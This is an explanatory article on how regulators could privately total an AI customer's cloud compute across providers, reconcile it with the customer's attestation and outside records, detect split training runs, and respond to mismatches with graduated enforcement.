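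One such technology, additive secret sharing, lets providers calculate a customer's total while each keeps its own figure secret. Suppose Provider A rents the customer 500 chips, Provider B 300 and Provider C 400. To keep the numbers small, they count in hundreds, so their figures are 5, 3 and 4. They also agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 105 becomes 5.

Provider A picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 61 and 18. It then picks a third, 26, so that the sum ends in 05 (61 + 18 + 26 = 105). These three numbers are its shares. It keeps the first, sends the second to Provider B and the third to Provider C. Providers B and C do the same with their own figures.

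| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's figure | 61 | 18 | 26 | 105 | 5 |
| Provider B's figure | 44 | 90 | 69 | 203 | 3 |
| Provider C's figure | 27 | 35 | 42 | 104 | 4 |
| Last two digits of each column | 32 | 43 | 37 | 112 | 12 |

Each provider adds up the column of shares it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The announced numbers are 32, 43 and 37. They add up to 112, and the last two digits give the total of 12, or 1,200 chips.

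Provider B has seen only one of Provider A's shares, the number 18, which A could have sent whatever its real figure was. Even if B and C compared the two shares they received, 18 and 26, they couldn't yet work out A's figure. It would be 5 if the missing share were 61, or 30 if it were 86, and every possibility is equally likely.

The method works only if the real total is smaller than 100, because a total of 105 would look like 5. A real system would use a much larger limit than 100 and could handle individual chips or operations in the same way.

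### Getting only "above" or "below"

The computers can compare the total with the threshold and reveal only whether the total is above it, so that providers can't subtract their own shares from the total.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is 758 H100s, so if a customer's compute is counted in hundreds of H100s, the customer is above the threshold when the total is greater than 7. Suppose the total is 12. In binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, 12 is 1100 and 7 is 0111. The first digit from the left that differs decides which number is larger. Here that is the first digit, which is 1 for the total and 0 for the threshold, so the answer is "above".

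The computers can follow these steps while the digits of the total remain split into shares. This takes more work than adding, which each computer can do alone with its own shares. The comparison involves multiplying hidden numbers, which requires the computers to exchange messages. The extra work shouldn't matter for a few thousand customers a month.

The providers could do these calculations themselves or send their shares to three independent servers, perhaps run by the regulator, a university and an auditing firm. The servers could send the answer only to the regulator, which would then learn which customers need full checks without holding a file of everyone's chip numbers. A thief who broke into the regulator's computers would therefore find much less. This is the best answer to the Cato Institute's concern about breaches.

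### Matching customers and using secure hardware

Providers could match records without showing each other their customer lists by replacing each customer identifier with a code and comparing the codes. An ordinary code offers little protection, however, because the full list of Legal Entity Identifiers is public, so anyone could convert every identifier on it to a code and look for matches.

Private matching, or private set intersection, uses codes that no provider can produce alone. Provider A scrambles its identifiers with a secret key and sends them to Provider B, which scrambles them again with its own key. Provider B's list is scrambled first by B and then by A. The order doesn't affect the result, so a shared customer ends up with the same code on both lists. In a toy example, scrambling means raising a number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by 23. If A's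 power is 3 and B's is 7, A turns the identifier 5 into 10, and B turns 10 into 14. In the other order, B turns 5 into 17, and A turns 17 into 14.

The basic form of this method reveals to the providers which customers they share, which is itself sensitive information. More elaborate versions can keep the matches hidden and feed them directly into the step that adds up the compute.

Secure hardware is a simpler alternative. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read, and can prove which program is running. Providers would send encrypted reports to such a machine, which would match the customers, add up their figures and release only the tiers. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, this kind of technology might also let customers prove detailed facts about their work without revealing their code or data.

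The drawback is that everyone has to trust the processor. In 2018 researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could extract data from the protected areas of Intel chips. Cloud providers own many of these machines, but they would also be a poor choice to host one, because they are the competitors who shouldn't see the data.

### The Boston wage-gap study

A public project in Boston has used related methods with real organizations. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women across the city's employers, but companies didn't want to disclose their payrolls. Researchers at Boston University built a website that hid each company's figures before they left the company's computer.

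The website added a random number to each figure. If a company's figure was 40 and the random number was 731, the university received 771. The company encrypted the 731 so that only the council could read it. The university added up the figures it received, the council added up the random numbers, and the difference between the two sums was the true total. Neither the university nor the council could work out one company's figure without the other's help.

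In 2016, 69 employers with about 112,600 employees took part in the study, which found that women earned about 77 cents for every dollar men earned. Because nobody could inspect a company's figures once they were hidden, the website had to check them for obvious mistakes first.

The study shows that organizations without cryptographers can use such a system, but its task was easier than counting one customer's compute. It produced totals for dozens of employers together, so a company that subtracted its own figures learned almost nothing about any other. A compute customer may have only two providers, and each could then subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. The study also didn't have to match records across employers, and a company had little to gain from lying.

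### What cryptography can't fix

Secret sharing adds up whatever figures the providers enter, so if Provider A reports 50 chips instead of 500, the total will be wrong and nobody will see an error. Each provider could be required to publish a digital fingerprint of its figures, which would keep them secret but prevent the provider from changing them later. An inspector could then check the original figures against the bills.

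Private matching makes mismatched identifiers harder to notice. A clerk who reads two records with the same address and nearly the same company name can ask whether they belong together, but private matching treats them as two unrelated customers and hides the similarity. Providers therefore need to agree on customer identifiers and correct errors before they scramble the data.

A participant can also cheat during the calculation. In the example, if Provider C announces 32 instead of 37, the total drops from 12 to 7 and the customer appears to be below the threshold. Stronger protocols include checks that would expose the change, but they require more computation.

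Collusion is harder to prevent. If B and C learn the exact total, they can subtract their own figures to find A's, however good the cryptography is. If they learn only the tier, they can still work out a minimum or maximum for A. If separate servers do the computation, the risk depends on the protocol. With some fast three-server protocols, the operators of any two servers can together read the data, so the servers should belong to organizations with different interests, and preferably not to three cloud companies.

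Splitting a person's record into random shares still counts as processing personal data, so a provider would probably need a legal basis for it under the GDPR. In the United States, it is unclear whether sending a single share to a government server would count as disclosing a customer's record. A law that requires the calculation could settle both questions, and could also require the least revealing method that works.

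The output deliberately identifies customers above the threshold, because the regulator needs their names to carry out the full checks and will then ask about their owners and plans. Cryptography mainly protects customers below the threshold, whose compute use the government would otherwise record just to establish that they don't need those checks.

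## Checking the total and acting on a mismatch

Cryptography can add up providers' figures without revealing them, but it can't show whether the figures were right. The simplest test is to compare their sum with the total the customer signed. If the sum is higher, the customer may have left something out, and if it is lower, a provider may have failed to report.

### One customer's figures, line by line

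Suppose a customer signs an attestation for June 30 that lists 650 H100s, or 10.3 million TPP, which is below the invented threshold of 12 million. The customer owns 200 of them, rents 370 directly from three providers and gets the last 80 through a reseller. The regulator compares the attestation with the reports it received, converting their figures into H100s where necessary.

| | Customer's attestation | Provider's report | Difference |
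|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| Provider B | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| Provider C | 120 | 360 | 240 |
| Reseller | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Own data center | 200 | None | Unknown |
| Total | 650 | 870 | |

If the regulator adds the customer's own 200 chips to those in the reports, it gets 1,070 H100s, or 16.9 million TPP. That is well above the threshold and 420 chips more than the customer declared, but most of the difference does not come from hidden compute.

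The regulator should first check the units, the dates and any resale, because it can often do this without contacting the customer. Provider C sent a TPP figure instead of a chip count, and based it on the advertised peak speed for calculations that skip zeros. This doubled the figure, making 180 chips look like 360. Provider A reported the customer's highest use in the quarter, although the customer had returned 40 chips on June 20. Provider B included 80 chips that it rents to the reseller, which reported them too.

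The customer had reserved and paid for another 60 chips at Provider A but hadn't switched them on, and it thought that only running chips counted.

| Reason for the difference | H100s | Add to the customer's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider C used the wrong peak speed | 180 | No |
| The customer had returned chips to Provider A | 40 | No |
| Provider B and the reseller reported the same chips | 80 | No |
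| The customer left out its idle reservation | 60 | Yes |
| Still unexplained, at Provider C | 60 | Yes, if they are the customer's |

The idle chips count because TPP measures the capacity a customer holds. If the threshold were in operations, the regulator should leave them out, since estimating from the bill at 34% utilization would add about 1.6 × 10^23 operations that never happened over 90 days. Large customers can easily end up paying for compute they don't use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic committed at least $111.1 billion to Google through July 2033 and must pay the difference if it spends less.

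Including the idle reservation, the customer has 710 chips, which is still below the threshold. Adding the last 60 would bring the total to 770 chips, or 12.2 million TPP, and trigger full checks, so the regulator has to ask whose they are. They might belong to a subsidiary that opened its own account, or to an unrelated company whose records the regulator has linked to the customer by mistake.

### Records from outside the cloud

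Comparing the two totals can't expose compute that is missing from both. For that, the regulator needs records that somebody made for another purpose.

Chip sales records are the most direct check on the total. If a distributor's records show that the customer bought 320 H100s, but the customer declares only 200 in its own data center, it should be able to account for the other 120. It may have sold them or put them in storage, or it may still be waiting for delivery.

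Governments often don't have this information. Malaysia is a major importer of AI chips, but its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on December 1, 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of the companies (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). The chip disclosures will cover only chips under US export controls, and the government doesn't expect to present its data center bill until 2027 (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026).

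An import record also doesn't show where a chip is now. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them.

Serial numbers can help trace hardware that has moved. Bloomberg's reporters found restricted Nvidia hardware at a Shanghai data center through loan documents, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. One company had listed a server rack, with its serial number, as collateral. A public warranty database identified the rack's manufacturer and a model name matching a product with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The manufacturer wouldn't say who had bought the rack, but a regulator with sales records listed by serial number could have looked up the buyer. The documents covered only that rack and one other server, so the reporters couldn't tell from them how much hardware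 the site contained.

Electricity use is a rougher guide. Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the customer's 200 H100s would need about 270 kilowatts. If its data center draws 600 kilowatts, the rest could be powering another 240 chips, or inefficient cooling and a lot of ordinary servers. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware's view that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. Power readings are better for ruling out counts that are too high, because a data center that never draws more than 300 kilowatts can't be running 1,000 H100s at full speed.

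The regulator should use meter readings instead of electricity bills. Malaysia plans to charge data centers for power they reserve but don't use, so an operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 will pay for all 100.

Company accounts may show payments to a provider that the customer left off its list. They are less useful for counting chips, because the count depends on the price per chip-hour. Suppose the customer in the example spends $3.7 million on cloud services over the next 90 days. At $3 per chip-hour, that pays for about 570 H100s, which matches the corrected total excluding the customer's own chips. At $3.80, it pays for about 450, which is what the customer originally declared.

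Most small customers don't publish accounts, and even a very large company's accounts may not be enough to check the total. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. It disclosed spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, but didn't break down its compute by chip type or state it in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It also redacted a total for its future spending commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two published figures, $518 billion from an earlier confidential prospectus and MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion, and warns that they have different bases.

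### What no cloud report covers

The total includes the customer's own 200 chips only because the customer declared them. Large developers are increasingly using hardware they control. CNA reports that Anthropic is moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and chips that it leases directly. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the real estate and power, partners also operate the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

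It may be unclear who should report chips in an arrangement like this. A colocation operator, which only provides the building, may see little more than its tenants' locked racks and their electricity use. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said these operators may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the compute, according to The Straits Times. So the duty to report should fall on the company that controls the chips, even if it is also the only one using them. The regulator could compare that company's reports with chip sales and leases.

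Providers in other countries may not have to report to the regulator, and their contracts may forbid voluntary reporting. Tan says confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators, and Malaysia's own trade ministry didn't yet have details of their customers in China. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with less oversight.

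Besides making suppliers ask about data centers' customer checks, the November 2026 export rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten notes that recipients headquartered in the US are exempt but must report monthly. These records could help BIS trace where chips went, but they weren't meant to add up what one customer rents from several foreign providers.

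A provider may also be too closely tied to a customer to be neutral. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it compute and resell its Claude models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The chip company AMD has committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with compute. If a regulator suspended such a customer, the provider could lose sales and the value of its investment, so it has a reason to underreport the customer's compute. A provider with a competing AI model might instead welcome an investigation that delays its rival.

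None of this is evidence that these companies would misreport. But when a provider has a large stake in a customer, the regulator shouldn't treat the provider's report as independent confirmation of the customer's attestation. The regulator could send an auditor to compare the report with the original bills and the data center's measurements.

### Finding a training run in separate jobs

Reconciliation can find missing chips but can't show whether a customer's separate jobs are parts of one large training run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to look for runs split up this way.

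Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can support training the most advanced models. Those providers would have to run KYC checks and report large jobs to a central body or to each other, using customer identifiers instead of names if necessary. They would also need to measure each job's compute and the data moving between its machines. Seferis and Fist believe providers already collect most of this information.

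Finally, Seferis and Fist assume that no developer will want to spend more than about 18 months on a training run, which usually takes about 100 days. They would therefore consider the method a success if hiding a run forced the developer to take three years or more, because the rest of the field would have moved on by then.

The method has three steps:

1. The provider sorts the customer's jobs. A job counts as training if the customer says so, or if its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines all exceed set limits. If only one or two do, it counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, since several small jobs may belong to one run.
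2. The regulator or provider adds up the customer's possible training jobs that follow one another, in every period in which they could form a single run. It tests both the total number of operations and the average rate.
3. It also adds jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If any combination exceeds the limit for the total or the rate, somebody inspects the customer's work.

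The rate limit would be low enough that a frontier training run that stayed under it would take three to four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires an average of about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 3,100 H100s at 34% utilization. A developer that used 40,000 H100s at one provider for 45 days, and then 40,000 at another, would compute at almost 13 times this rate. A regulator that received reports promptly could therefore notice the run long before it passed 10^26 operations.

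However, any job above the rate limit leads to an inspection, even if it isn't training. A company that uses 4,000 H100s to answer users' questions could exceed the limit all year. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect harmless work than miss a dangerous run, and they find the extra inspections acceptable because few companies can afford to train frontier models. But at $3 per chip-hour, using 3,100 H100s for 90 days costs about $20 million, which many companies that have never trained a frontier model can afford.

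A customer might try to disguise training as another kind of work. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity, since the training still needs the same compute and communication. Their argument is persuasive if the limits are low enough, though more harmless jobs will also exceed low limits.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method can fail when the sites training a model hardly communicate. It adds simultaneous jobs together only if they exchange enough data, so it could treat parts of the same run as unrelated. They think regulators might then need hardware that can prove what it has been running.

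Training across distant sites has improved, but it still requires sending a lot of data between them. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest runs over the ordinary internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. At 2 gigabits per second, a connection moves about 1.9 petabytes in 90 days, which a provider that meters traffic should be able to see.

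Seferis and Fist go through the ways a customer might split or disguise a run and explain why the method should find it, but they don't test the method on real cloud records. They therefore can't say how many runs it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. Public datasets of cloud jobs wouldn't have helped much because, as they point out, those datasets don't represent frontier training.

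The customer's chip total doesn't depend on how much the sites communicate. It can't show whether the chips worked on the same model, but a regulator enforcing a threshold of 12 million TPP doesn't need to know that.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a regulator checks 2,000 customers, five of which are hiding compute. Its test catches all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the 1,995 honest customers, or about 40. Only about 11% of the 45 or so flagged customers are hiding compute, even though the test correctly clears 98% of honest customers.

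| False-alarm rate | Honest customers flagged | Violators flagged | Chance that a flagged customer is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2% | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 5 | 71% |

Checking every quarter increases the number of false alarms. If they occur independently from quarter to quarter, an honest customer has about an 8% chance of at least one in a year, so about 155 honest customers would get at least one. In practice, the same customers may get them repeatedly, because a reseller with complicated contracts will still have them next quarter.

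The regulator can avoid many false flags by first checking whether units, dates, resale or idle reservations explain a difference. If these checks clear 36 of the 40 honest customers and none of the violators, five of the nine remaining flags are real.

A fixed percentage would be a poor rule for deciding which small differences the regulator could ignore. The 60 unexplained chips in the example are only 8% of the corrected total, but a regulator that ignored anything under 10% would put the customer in the wrong tier. A customer that declares 10,000 chips but has 10,300 gets full checks either way. The regulator should prioritize differences that could change a customer's tier, and deal with the others when the customer next renews its attestation.

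The regulator won't flag some violators, because their hidden compute is missing from all its records. Heim and colleagues criticized both Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, for lacking robust spot checks, meaning random inspections. Such inspections could find unreported chips, but they mainly deter violations. If the regulator inspected 20 of the 2,000 customers at random, it would have only about a 5% chance of choosing any of the five violators.

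### From a query to a suspension

With most flags likely to be false, the regulator should start with the response that costs an honest customer least:

| Response | When to use it | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An unexplained difference could change the tier | A few hours of work |
| Correction | The customer confirms a mistake | A new attestation |
| Higher tier | The corrected total is above the threshold, or the customer doesn't answer in time | Full checks |
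| Inspection | The answer conflicts with bills or outside records | Staff time and some loss of confidentiality |
| Suspension | There is good evidence of deliberate concealment, or the customer refuses an inspection | Possibly its whole business |

In the example, the regulator would send a query about the 60 chips at Provider C and allow perhaps 15 working days for an answer. The customer might discover that its Irish subsidiary had opened an account in May. It would then sign a corrected attestation for 770 H100s and go through the full checks. The regulator would have little reason to fine the customer unless it had made the same mistake before, because customers who expect a fine for every correction will be slower to admit mistakes.

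If the customer denies that the chips are its own, the regulator should ask Provider C for the account's registration documents and payment details. An inspection makes sense only if these contradict the customer's denial. Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers of chips the customer owns with sales records, and its cloud contracts with providers' bills. They could also ask for software logs showing where the customer sent its work. Anthropic, for example, has built a system that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it probably has such records.

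An inventory is more convincing if the customer doesn't choose who does it. The Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, which US authorities are investigating over possible violations of chip export controls, hired a law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. It has denied wrongdoing and says it has cooperated with BIS inspections, but it hasn't disclosed how many chips it owns or what the inspectors examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A regulator could choose the auditor and let the customer pay for the audit.

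A compute regulator needs much stronger evidence to suspend a customer than to query it. When Malaysia faced claims that data center tenants had re-exported restricted chips, Johari wanted to know who had done it and see the shipping documents before accusing anyone. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Likewise, a compute regulator shouldn't suspend a customer over an unexplained difference alone. It should have a specific record that contradicts the customer, such as a bill for chips that the customer denies renting.

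A suspension can also leave the customer paying for chips it can't use. The customer's 570 rented chips cost about $41,000 a day at $3 per chip-hour, and those charges may continue during the suspension if the contract requires payment regardless of use. The regulator should therefore set an end date for each suspension and let the customer save its work first, unless waiting would be dangerous.

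A customer should be able to contest any response more serious than a query. To do that, it needs to see the records the regulator is using, with other companies' details removed, and to have someone outside the investigation review them. For a suspension, the review should take days rather than months. If the reviewer finds that the 60 chips belong to another company, the regulator also has to correct the customer identifier in Provider C's records, or the customer will get the same query next quarter.
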